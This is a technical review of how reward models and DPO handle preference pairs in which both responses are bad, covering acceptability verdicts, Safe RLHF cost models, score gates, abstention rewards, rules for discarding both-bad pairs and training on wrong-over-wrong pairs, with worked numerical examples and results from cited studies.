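Frick and colleagues used this version to send each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 their best system reached first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points ahead of the strongest single chatbot available to it. This result is good evidence for the rankings, but it doesn't test the zero point, because moving zero doesn't change which chatbot scores highest. The zero point would matter if a developer wanted to find prompts that every available chatbot is likely to fail.

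### Adding verdicts to the Bradley–Terry loss

A "neither" vote leaves the two responses unranked. If annotators choose the better response and also judge whether each one is acceptable, the loss can use all three answers. Let s be +1 for an acceptable response and −1 for an unacceptable one. Then

$$L = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_w - r_l) - \log \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_w r_w) - \log \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_l r_l).$$

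The first term is the standard Bradley–Terry loss for the chosen response w and the rejected response l. The other two terms push the rewards of acceptable responses above zero and those of unacceptable responses below zero.

In this example, the annotator prefers A but judges both responses unacceptable, and both scores start at 0. With a step size of 1, the comparison raises A by 0.5 and lowers B by 0.5, and the verdicts lower each by another 0.5. A stays at 0 and B drops to −1. On the next step, the comparison raises A by only 0.27 because A is already ahead, while the verdict still lowers it by 0.5. A falls to −0.23 and B to −1.54, so both scores are below zero and A still ranks higher.

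The next table gives the effect of one label under each rule when both scores start at 0.

| Training rule | Label | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | A preferred | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Outside option | A chosen | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Outside option | Neither | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Bradley–Terry with verdicts | A preferred, both acceptable | +1 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry with verdicts | A preferred, only A acceptable | +1 | −1 |
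| Bradley–Terry with verdicts | A preferred, neither acceptable | 0 | −1 |

The verdicts also deal with flaws that both responses share. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, A and B give the same wrong answer but only A shows its working, while C gives the right answer without working. The reward model again starts with zero weight on "working" and "wrong". After two training steps on the pair of A and B, the scores are as follows.

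| Training rule and label | A (wrong, with working) | B (wrong) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry: A preferred | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside option: neither | −1.66 | −1.14 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry with verdicts: A preferred, neither acceptable | −1.31 | −1.54 | 0 |

Only the combined loss puts all three responses in the right order. Plain Bradley–Terry training never penalises the mistake that A and B share. Training on the "neither" vote alone does, but it also penalises the working, because an annotator rejected a response that included it. A reward model that scores responses by their traits can therefore rank A and B even though the vote doesn't, and here it wrongly ranks B above A. Adding the annotator's preference for A prevents this by raising the score for working.

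A neural network must distinguish far more than two traits, and it may learn from other pairs that showing one's work is good. But the problem is the same, because an absolute judgment marks a response as a failure without identifying which part was at fault.

### The same loss in Safe RLHF

This combination of terms has been in use since 2023, but only for safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. Annotators checked each response against fourteen categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

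A high cost means a harmful response, so the signs are reversed. For a pair in which h is the more harmful response and m the milder one, with s equal to +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, the loss is

$$L_C = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(C_h - C_m) - \log \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_h C_h) - \log \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_m C_m).$$

Replacing each cost C with −r gives the loss from the previous section. Dai and colleagues interpret the zero much as Rho and Lee do. They treat each safety label as a comparison with a virtual response on the border between safe and unsafe. Nobody has to write that response, since the loss uses only its score.

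In each of three rounds, the researchers collected new labels and trained a new cost model. These models correctly classified responses as safe or unsafe 85% to 96% of the time, and identified the more harmful of two responses 74% to 76% of the time. The researchers then used the cost model and that round's reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter assistant to maximise helpfulness while keeping its average cost below a limit. The weight on the cost rose when the average was above the limit and fell when it was below, which is only possible if the cost scale has a meaningful zero. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%.

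They also tried using a plain safety classifier as the cost, without any ranking, and it improved harmlessness much less, which supports keeping the comparisons. However, they limited only the average cost, because they found it hard to enforce a limit on every response. Two responses with costs of −3 and 2 average −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

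### Can the ranking overrule the verdicts?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the ranking term can push a safe response onto the unsafe side of zero. Suppose a very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators keep judging another safe response to be slightly more harmful. Each comparison raises the cost of that other response, and each safety label lowers it. With N comparisons and K labels, its cost C settles where

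$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(C) = \frac{N}{K}\left(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(C + 0.9)\right).$$

When there are twice as many comparisons as labels, C is about 0.1, so the model classifies a safe response as unsafe. The paper argues that five responses to a prompt are enough to cause this, because they form ten pairs but have only five labels.

That count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues used, which includes both safety labels for every pair, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. With one label per comparison, the equation gives a cost of −0.45. Ranking still moves the response's cost towards zero, but the cost stays negative.

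The objection does apply to a developer who collects many comparisons and few verdicts. When both responses in a pair are bad, the error would be dangerous because the better one would score too high. If a bad response keeps beating a worse one that scores −0.9, two comparisons per verdict are enough to raise the better one's score above zero. A developer can avoid this by repeating the verdict on a response each time it appears in a pair, or by giving verdicts more weight in the loss.

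Pandit and colleagues instead drop the comparisons and train a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. People preferred the resulting assistant to other systems about 60% of the time. This doesn't show whether dropping the comparisons helped, because Pandit and colleagues also changed the training data and the way the policy is penalised. So it doesn't necessarily contradict Dai and colleagues, whose classifier did worse than the combined loss.

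They also use the classifier in best-of-N. Each response keeps its helpfulness score unless its cost exceeds a limit, in which case it loses points in proportion to the excess. This protects users only when at least one of the N responses is safe, because the rule returns a response even if all of them are over the limit.

### Ratings first, then comparisons

Ratings also provide absolute information. In 2024, Wang and colleagues combined training on ratings with training on preferences, using NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, which had both for the same responses. They started from Llama 3.1 70B and measured the results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses first.

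An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", raised the score to 92.7. Training only on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 gave 93.0. Training first on the ratings and then with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss gave 93.7, so both kinds of data helped. A further refinement raised the score to 94.1.

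None of this tested whether the model could recognise an unacceptable response. RewardBench only compares scores within a pair, so adding 100 to every score would leave the results unchanged. The second stage of training also did not constrain the scores to the 0-to-4 scale, and the team had excluded the "neither" votes.

Accurate absolute scores guarantee fairly accurate comparisons. If every score is within 0.5 of its true value, the gap between any two scores is within 1 of the true gap. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a similar result for average errors. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model can get every gap right while scoring every response too high by the same amount. In practice, training on absolute scores doesn't reliably produce better rankings. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites experiments on mathematics and speech quality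 in which training on pairs did better, and others on Atari games in which neither method was consistently better.

### Reward models with an absolute scale

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two in a different way. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale instead of producing a single score. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that A's rating is higher. Some training pairs also have a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response, and the loss pushes that response's probability into the matching part of the scale.

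Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 9 and "bad" covers 1 to 3. When both responses are bad, training pushes the chosen response's score towards 3 and the rejected response's score towards 1. The comparison can separate them only within the bad range, so winning many such pairs can't push a response's score into the acceptable range. The method also accepts pairs without quality labels, so a developer can collect those labels for only part of the data.

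On three benchmarks, the quality labels raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size, and accuracy on RewardBench fell slightly. But these benchmarks mostly test ranking, which the labels were never likely to improve much. A fair test would measure how often the model accepts a bad response or rejects a good one, as Rho and Lee did.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models with learned thresholds that divide the gap between two responses' scores into levels such as "slightly better" and "much better". The word "threshold" can be misleading in this literature, because these thresholds don't show whether either response is good enough. Two terrible responses with a large gap between their scores would still count as a strong preference.

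### Gates that cancel the score

Several training systems from 2026 enforce a minimum standard with a *gate*, a rule that removes the reward from any response that fails a key check. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026), a language model judges each piece of business advice on eleven yes-or-no criteria. The quality score is zero if following the advice would seriously harm the business. Otherwise, it is the share of the other ten criteria that the advice meets. *CARE* (2026) similarly sets the score to zero if a response breaks any rule meant to prevent reward gaming.

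A hard gate marks responses as unacceptable without ranking them. Two harmful pieces of advice both score zero, however different they are, so if every response fails the gate, the scores give no basis for preferring any of them. The financial system also gives zero to safe advice that meets none of the ten criteria, and −0.5 to output that a program can't read, so it scores a formatting error lower than advice that could ruin a company. Developers who use gates should check what score each kind of failure gets.

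A softer gate keeps some of the ranking. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a reward based on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well an answer matches the correct one. The reward multiplies extra points for qualities such as citing evidence by F1 × sigmoid(F1), which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. In the arithmetic example, neat working would add to the reward only if the answer was right. This method needs a correct answer to compare against, which many prompts don't have.

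### Making the refusal a response

The outside option can also be a real response. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) created training pairs from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question using ten passages of legal text. In half the cases, the researchers had removed the passage with the answer and related passages. A model could then invent an answer or say that the passages were insufficient.

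When the evidence was missing, the researchers labelled any abstention better than any attempted answer. They discarded pairs of two attempted answers as ties, so the reward model wasn't trained to rank one made-up answer above another. It could still learn that both were unacceptable, because each was labelled worse than an abstention. Ordinary preference training is enough for this, since the model gives the abstention its own score, which doesn't need to be fixed at zero.

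A developer could use the same idea in best-of-N by adding a standard refusal to the sixteen attempted answers and returning the refusal if it scores highest. The refusal's score is then a separate threshold for each prompt, much like C(x) in Rho and Lee's model.

A reward model may learn to recognise refusals by their form instead of judging whether one is warranted. Refusals tend to be short, and Franzone and colleagues found that length differences strongly affected what their models learned. Adding length-balanced pairs improved the results substantially, and their best mixture of training data raised accuracy on their legal benchmark by up to 25.6 percentage points. The training data also needs prompts where a good answer is preferred to a refusal, or the assistant will learn to decline everything.

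## When should both-bad pairs be discarded?

An outside option lets a reward model learn from a vote against both responses. Ordinary Bradley–Terry and DPO training need a winner, so they can't use such a vote directly, and the simplest choice for a developer who relies on them is to discard the pair.

Labels on both-bad pairs can be poor value, because a nearly random label takes as much paid time as an informative one. Discarding the pair afterwards doesn't recover that time, though a "neither" option that ends the task early can save some of it.

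The label also marks a bad response as "chosen", and developers usually train a model to imitate the chosen responses before applying DPO, as *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) does. The imitation stage doesn't use the rejected responses, so the model learns a bad chosen response exactly as it would learn a good one.

The case for discarding a both-bad pair is strongest when annotators can't agree on the label or when the pair will train the policy. The case is weaker when several annotators independently reached the same ranking, since the label then isn't random, or when the pair will train a reward model, which doesn't learn to imitate responses.

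### How many "neither" votes should it take?

NVIDIA's two datasets used different rules for "neither" votes. In 2024, Wang and colleagues excluded only those votes and kept the other votes on the same pair. Fewer than 10% of samples had under three usable votes, either for this reason or because annotators had skipped the task. In 2025, a single "neither" vote removed the whole sample. The 2025 paper attributes this rule to the earlier dataset, but the 2024 paper describes excluding only the individual votes.

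The milder rule can turn a near-unanimous rejection into a preference. If four annotators out of five vote "neither" and the fifth slightly prefers response A, the only vote left is for A.

The stricter rule can remove good data. The table compares it with two alternatives, under the assumption that each annotator independently has a 10% chance of voting "neither" on a decent pair and an 80% chance of doing so on a both-bad pair.

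| Remove the pair if | Decent pair, 3 annotators | Decent pair, 5 annotators | Both-bad pair, 3 annotators | Both-bad pair, 5 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one votes "neither" | 27% | 41% | 99% | 99.97% |
| Most vote "neither" | 3% | 1% | 90% | 94% |
| All vote "neither" | 0.1% | 0.001% | 51% | 33% |

As annotators are added, only the majority rule becomes more accurate on both-bad pairs and decent pairs alike. Under the one-vote rule, extra annotators mainly raise the chance of discarding a decent pair.

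Real annotators don't err independently, so these figures are only a guide. If 10% of all votes are "neither" but they all fall on the same tenth of the pairs, the one-vote rule removes 10% of the data no matter how many people vote on each pair.

NVIDIA's 2025 procedure also treats two kinds of outlier differently. Suppose three annotators find Response 2 better and a fourth finds Response 1 much better. The procedure drops the fourth vote and keeps the sample. If the fourth annotator votes "neither" instead, the procedure discards the whole sample.

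In the voter model, the one-vote rule lets the strictest annotator decide. Adding annotators makes the standard stricter, because it raises the chance that one of them has a very high threshold. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) sensibly suggests assigning more annotators to difficult pairs. Under a one-vote rule, this could backfire, because the pairs with the most annotators would be the most likely to be discarded.

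### Finding both-bad pairs without a button

Anthropic-HH has no "neither" votes, so anyone who wants to remove its both-bad pairs has to find them another way. Yeh and colleagues used their relabelling of 160 pairs to design an automatic method, *Source-Aware Cleaning*, which sorts the whole dataset by how many of eight reward models agree with the original label. The method produces the HH-Clean dataset.

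| Reward models that agree with the label | Share of helpfulness pairs | Share of harmlessness pairs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | Reverse the label |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | Keep the helpfulness pairs, remove the harmlessness pairs |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | Keep |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | Keep |

The labels in the first row looked like mistakes. In one example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed and toys. The removed group is a proxy for both-bad pairs, because "both are bad" was a common verdict in it. The method reverses about 7% of the dataset's labels and removes about 8% of its pairs.

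This proxy is imprecise. The annotators also found many both-bad pairs among the harmlessness pairs on which four to seven reward models agreed with the label, and the method keeps all of those. The method almost certainly also removes some pairs that have an acceptable response.

To test the method, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with DPO on HH-Clean and compared it with a model trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged both models' answers to 100 prompts, and the HH-Clean model won or tied on 77% of them. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 points. Counting ties as successes also inflates the result, since two equally good models would score above 50%.

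They compared the method with ten alternatives. Four, listed in the table, used the eight reward models' votes without regard to why a label might be wrong. The other six removed or reversed labels according to GPT-4o, to a single reward model, or to a set of models trained on the same dataset. A separate reward model scored the answers on the full test set.

| Treatment of the training data | Average reward |
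|---|---|
| None | 5.30 |
| Remove pairs where no reward model agrees with the label | 5.49 |
| Reverse those labels | 6.00 |
| Remove pairs where at most three agree | 7.14 |
| Source-Aware Cleaning | 7.32 |
| Reverse all labels where at most three agree | 7.40 |

The best of the other six, removing every pair whose label a single reward model disputed, scored 7.22.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that excluding both-bad data improves the assistant, but their experiment doesn't isolate that effect. In the closest comparison, both versions reverse the labels that match no reward model's ranking. Source-Aware Cleaning also removes the disputed harmlessness pairs, and it scored 7.32, compared with 6.00 for the other version. However, most of the reward models' rankings contradict the labels on those pairs, so the gain could come from removing wrong labels rather than bad responses. Reversing every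 disputed label scored slightly higher than Source-Aware Cleaning and kept all the both-bad pairs in the data.

The scores also favour any method that brings the labels closer to the reward models' rankings. The scoring model wasn't one of the eight, but reward models often rank responses similarly. A fairer test would compare removing pairs that people had marked as both-bad with removing the same number of other pairs on which the reward models disagreed just as much.

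Yeh and Li later tested thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets. Their definition of low-quality data includes pairs in which both responses are poor, but none of the methods is designed to detect such pairs. One method had GPT-4o score each response, which could have revealed pairs with two low scores, but the method used the scores only to check which response was better.

Their results do give reason for caution about cleaning in general. Removing pairs whose label conflicted with a majority of six reward models gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, but reversing the same labels was much riskier. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while reversal lowered it to 3.18. On HelpSteer2, where NVIDIA had already filtered out outlying ratings, eight of the thirteen cleaning methods gave the model a lower reward than no cleaning.

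### Skipped comparisons in robot training

Researchers who train simulated robots from human comparisons had a rule for discarding poor pairs before chat assistants were common. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the framework and credits it to Christiano and colleagues (2017), among others. A teacher watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one, calls them equal, or calls them incomparable. If the teacher calls them incomparable, the system discards the comparison.

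*B-Pref* replaces the human teacher with a program that knows each clip's true reward, so that researchers can repeat experiments cheaply. One version of the program skips a comparison when

$$\max(R_A, R_B) < \delta,$$

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two clips. This is the definition of a both-bad pair in the voter model, with δ as the acceptability threshold. The threshold isn't fixed, though. Lee and colleagues set it at a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length. If the policy averages 25 points per clip, the teacher skips a pair only when both clips earn less than 2.5. As the robot improves, the standard rises with it.

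On the hard task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, skipping pairs worked better than labelling every pair perfectly. The perfect labels contained no errors, so skipping can't have helped by removing random ones. Perhaps the reward model learns little about walking from a ranking of two very bad clips. The explanation is uncertain, partly because the discussion of this result describes the skipped pairs as similar in behaviour, which doesn't match the algorithm's rule for skipping.

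Wrong labels did more damage than missing ones. Learning generally went well with a teacher who skipped poor pairs, but often badly with one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. If annotators would otherwise guess, letting them skip seems better.

Skipping a pair does less harm in robot training than in a chat dataset. The robot has one task and keeps producing new clips of it, so the teacher will see better pairs on the same task later. A preference dataset for an assistant usually has one pair per prompt, so discarding the pair also removes the prompt.

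### When both responses are unsafe

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, derive a discard rule from a safety requirement. Their training data ranks two responses by helpfulness and labels each as safe or unsafe. Before applying a version of DPO, they edit each pair:

- if the chosen response is safe, they keep the pair;
- if the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, they swap the two;
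- if both are unsafe, they discard the pair.

The reason for the last step is that the ideal policy gives every unsafe response a probability of zero, so their order makes no difference. In practice, the more helpful of two unsafe responses may well also be the more dangerous one, as with two sets of instructions for a bomb, so training on such a pair with DPO could make the assistant worse.

The proof assumes that the starting policy has at least a small chance of responding safely to each prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this assumption mild because a refusal is always possible. Correctness has no equally easy fallback, since an assistant that declines to work out the time in Singapore leaves the user still not knowing when to phone.

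Comparing four versions of DPO, all starting from the same fine-tuned model, gives some idea of the effect of discarding both-bad pairs. A separate cost model classified the answers as harmless or not.

| Training data | Harmless answers |
|---|---|
| All pairs, ranked by helpfulness | 38.6% |
| Only pairs whose chosen response is safe | 50.5% |
| Pairs ranked by harmlessness | 76.8% |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% |

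The second version and SafeDPO both leave out every pair with two unsafe responses, so the large difference between their results must come from the rest of SafeDPO's method. SafeDPO swaps the labels in pairs where an unsafe response beat a safe one, and its loss requires a wider margin between safe and unsafe responses. Discarding pairs with an unsafe winner raised the harmless share by only 12 percentage points, and some of that gain came from dropping pairs with one safe response.

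The third version did better than the second, even though nothing in its description suggests a filter for unsafe pairs. This suggests that the criterion used to label pairs can matter more than whether the developer discards both-bad ones. Ranking two unsafe responses by harmlessness at least favors the less harmful one. But helpfulness fell from 10 to 1, on a scale where the starting model scores 0.

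Meta kept pairs with two unsafe responses for Llama 2, but this is compatible with Kim and colleagues' decision. They trained the policy directly, while Meta trained a reward model, which has to score unsafe responses during training. But Kim and colleagues' argument is about a policy that has finished learning. A real policy still produces some unsafe answers, and it would be better if those were the milder ones.

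### What discarding does to the prompts

A policy is more likely to produce two unacceptable responses to a hard prompt than to an easy one, so discarding both-bad pairs shifts a dataset towards easy prompts. Suppose a developer collects one pair for each of 500 easy and 500 hard prompts. Each response has a 10% chance of being unacceptable on an easy prompt and a 60% chance on a hard one, and the two responses in a pair fail independently. Discarding both-bad pairs would remove, on average, 5 easy pairs and 180 hard pairs, which reduces the share of hard prompts from 50% to about 39%.

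| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs collected | 500 | 500 |
| Both-bad pairs discarded | 5 | 180 |
| Pairs left | 495 | 320 |
| Unacceptable responses before discarding | 10% | 60% |
| Unacceptable responses after discarding | 9% | 38% |

Discarding both-bad pairs reduces hard prompts from 50% of the dataset to 39%. It also makes the policy look better than it is, because the failure rate on hard prompts is 38% in the remaining pairs instead of 60%. The distortion would be greater if the two responses always failed together, because the developer would discard 300 hard pairs and the remaining 200 would contain no failures.

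Nobody seems to have measured this effect on prompt difficulty directly, but Source-Aware Cleaning shows how a discard rule can change a dataset's make-up. It removes 31% of the harmlessness pairs and none of the helpfulness pairs, which lowers the harmlessness share of the dataset from about 27% to 20%, based on the group sizes Yeh and colleagues report. The both-bad pairs they found include requests for help robbing a neighbour and making a pipe bomb, where an assistant most needs to learn a better answer.

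Giving the remaining hard pairs more weight can restore the overall balance. In the example, each would count about 1.6 times (500/320). But these pairs come only from hard prompts on which the policy sometimes succeeds. If the policy always fails on a certain kind of prompt, no pairs of that kind remain to reweight.

### Leave the pair out of training, but keep the record

A developer can avoid most of these losses by excluding a both-bad pair from training without deleting it. The record should include the prompt, both responses, every annotator's vote, the date and the version of the policy. The developer can then use it to measure where the policy fails and to choose which prompts to collect again.

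Before filtering, the developer can report the share of both-bad pairs for each kind of prompt. If the rate were 4% on recipes and 40% on tax questions, the developer would know to focus on tax questions, but the filtered dataset alone would not show this difference. Comparing the mix of prompts before and after filtering would also show how much the discard rule had changed the data.

To collect new responses to a prompt, the developer can draw more from the same policy, wait for a better version, or use a stronger model. If responses fail independently 60% of the time, the chance that all fail is 36% with two draws, 13% with four and under 2% with eight. A good response can then be paired with one of the old bad ones, so the training data gains a comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable response. A prompt that has already produced two bad responses is probably harder than average,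 so more draws will help less than they would at a 60% failure rate. Some prompts will get no acceptable response until a person writes one.

Testing a new policy on prompts selected because of past failures can make it look better than it is. In the example, two new responses to a discarded hard prompt would both be unacceptable only 36% of the time, down from the original 100%, even if the policy hadn't changed. To find out whether a new policy is better on these prompts, the developer should draw fresh responses from both the old and new policies and have the same annotators judge them without knowing which policy produced each one.

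## When does a choice between two bad responses improve the assistant?

A developer who keeps a pair in which both responses are bad hopes the policy will learn from the difference between them instead of copying the less bad one. DPO allows this because it compares how the two probabilities change and doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely.

For a response y, let π(y) be its probability under the policy during training and π_ref(y) its probability before DPO began. DPO gives the response the reward

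$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where β is a positive constant that controls how far the policy may drift. The reward starts at zero and becomes positive if training makes the response more likely. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

$$L = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(w) - r(l)).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. It depends only on the size of the gap and falls whenever the gap widens. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that the gap can widen in three ways: the chosen response becomes more likely while the rejected one becomes less likely, both become more likely, or both become less likely.

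### Where the lost probability goes

Imagine a simple policy that can give three answers to the Singapore question: 8pm, 10pm and one other. At the start, 8pm and 10pm each have a probability of 45%, and the other answer has 10%. The policy has one adjustable number, which makes later times more or less likely. Each extra hour multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor, and the policy then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%.

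An annotator prefers 10pm to 8pm, and training continues until 10pm is three times as likely as 8pm. With β at 1, the reward gap is log 3, or 1.1, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.29. The table shows how the final probabilities depend on the other answer.

| Other answer | 8pm | 10pm | Other answer's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1pm | 25% | 75% | 0.1% | 0.29 |
| 5am the next day | 2.8% | 8.5% | 88.6% | 0.29 |
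| 11am the next day | 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.29 |

If the other possible answer is 1pm, the policy learns to give the wrong answer, 10pm. If it is 5am the next day, which is correct in winter, both wrong answers lose most of their probability and the policy learns the right time from a pair that didn't contain it. This happens because the policy learned only to prefer later times, and the correct time is later than both 8pm and 10pm. The same preference favors times that are too late. If the policy could say both 5am and 11am and they were equally likely at the start, 11am would end up 27 times as likely as 5am.

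The chosen answer loses probability here because one number controls all three answers. If each answer had its own adjustable score, training on this pair would raise the probability of 10pm to 68% and could never lower it. Language models are closer to the policy with one shared number, since all their responses depend on the same parameters.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the chosen response becomes less likely even as the loss keeps falling. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token responses (a token is a word or part of a word). When the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one. A model trained to prefer "no" to "never" might therefore say "yes". They add that displacement isn't always a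 problem, and when both responses are bad, it may be what the developer wants.

This also happens outside toy cases. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared a model before and after DPO and found that both the chosen and rejected responses in the test set had become less likely on average. A developer who tracks only the loss and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward can't tell which responses have become more likely instead.

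DPO can also make a bad response more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a single training step raises a response's probability when the response wins more often than the policy's current rewards predict. At the start of training those rewards are all zero, so the predicted win rate is 50%. A bad response that is usually compared with worse ones will win more often than that, so the first step will raise its probability.

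### Training on wrong answers only

In 2024, Yao and colleagues tested DPO on pairs in which both answers were wrong. They used the shortest-path and biography tasks, with their measures of how wrong an answer was, and two multiple-choice tasks. For Knowledge Crosswords, a puzzle with three blanks, they measured the share of blanks filled correctly. For commonsense questions, they used a separate model's rating of how plausible the selected option was.

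Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered each question ten times, and the researchers threw out the correct answers. Because they wanted a method for tasks with no known answers, they had language models label the pairs and used the measures mainly to check the labels.

The labels were often poor. When GPT-4o picked the less wrong of two answers, it agreed with the measure 56.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Asking again with the answers in the opposite order, and dropping pairs on which the verdict changed, raised agreement to 62.4%. Scoring each answer from 0 to 5 worked better still, with agreement of 64.1% on the half of the pairs with the widest score gaps and 70.9% on the widest tenth. GPT-4o was worse at judging its own mistakes. On the crosswords, it agreed with the measure on 79% of the widest-gap pairs from Llama 3 8B but only 40% of its own.

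The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on sets of 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on pairs from all three models. GPT-4o's scores determined the wrong-over-wrong labels. "Half and half" combines right-over-wrong pairs with the widest tenth of wrong-over-wrong pairs.

| Task | Before | Wrong only, widest half | Wrong only, widest tenth | Right over wrong | Half and half |
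|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 55.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 78.7 | 71.1 |
| Shortest path | 14.2 | 22.1 | 30.3 | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| Biographies | 2.7 | 6.5 | 12.9 | – | – |
| Commonsense | 66.9 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 65.5 |

Training on pairs of wrong answers more than doubled accuracy on the shortest-path task and worked slightly better than training on pairs with a correct answer. On the crosswords, wrong-answer pairs barely helped, while right-over-wrong pairs added 23 points. Yao and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement than multiple-choice ones. The difference may also arise because a model that keeps shortening its paths will eventually reach the shortest one, whereas a preference for one wrong set of names over another gives little information about which names are right.

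Keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps helped a lot on paths and biographies but not on the crosswords. Accuracy on commonsense questions fell to 66.0% when the researchers used pairs from Llama 3 8B alone and kept the half with the widest gaps. Six of the eight versions trained on commonsense pairs scored below the original model on HellaSwag, another commonsense test. On the crosswords, four of eight versions became worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

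Each test set had only about 60 questions (fewer for one task), so differences of a point or two mean little. The larger gains are harder to dismiss, but it isn't clear that they came from the rankings. Across the tasks, more accurate labels didn't reliably lead to more correct answers. On the shortest-path task, labels taken from the measure itself raised accuracy to only 22.6%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4o's widest gaps. The main comparisons also don't include a version with the labels reversed, which would have shown how much of the gain came from DPO training itself.

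A developer who has correct answers can raise accuracy more by using right-over-wrong pairs. On the three tasks with a full set of results, these pairs raised accuracy by 13 points on average, compared with 6 for wrong-over-wrong pairs and 10 for a half-and-half mix of the two. However, a half-and-half mix gave the best average match between confidence and accuracy.

### Delta learning

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed more broadly that a pair can improve a model that already writes better responses than the chosen one, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. They call this difference in quality the "delta".

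They began with the UltraFeedback preference dataset and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on what was left. Supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate the chosen responses, cut its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5.

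A second experiment used an easily counted quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. After supervised training on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average was 6.1, close to the original. The model had learned the direction of the preference and went far beyond any example in the data, as did the policy that ended up at 11am.

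The main test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Its developers had built a preference dataset from 271,000 prompts, using responses from much larger models and GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write all the chosen responses and an even smaller model from the same family write all the rejected ones. No one judged the pairs to assign these labels, but GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them in the best-performing dataset.

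| Pairs used for DPO | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 dataset | much larger models | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks, and the models differ widely on some of them. Qwen 2.5 3B is about as strong as Tülu overall but scores 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, where Tülu starts at 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on those problems could come from learning from a model that is better at them. The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B give clearer evidence. That model scores 66.2 on school mathematics, well below Tülu's 76.0, yet its responses helped raise Tülu to 79.8.

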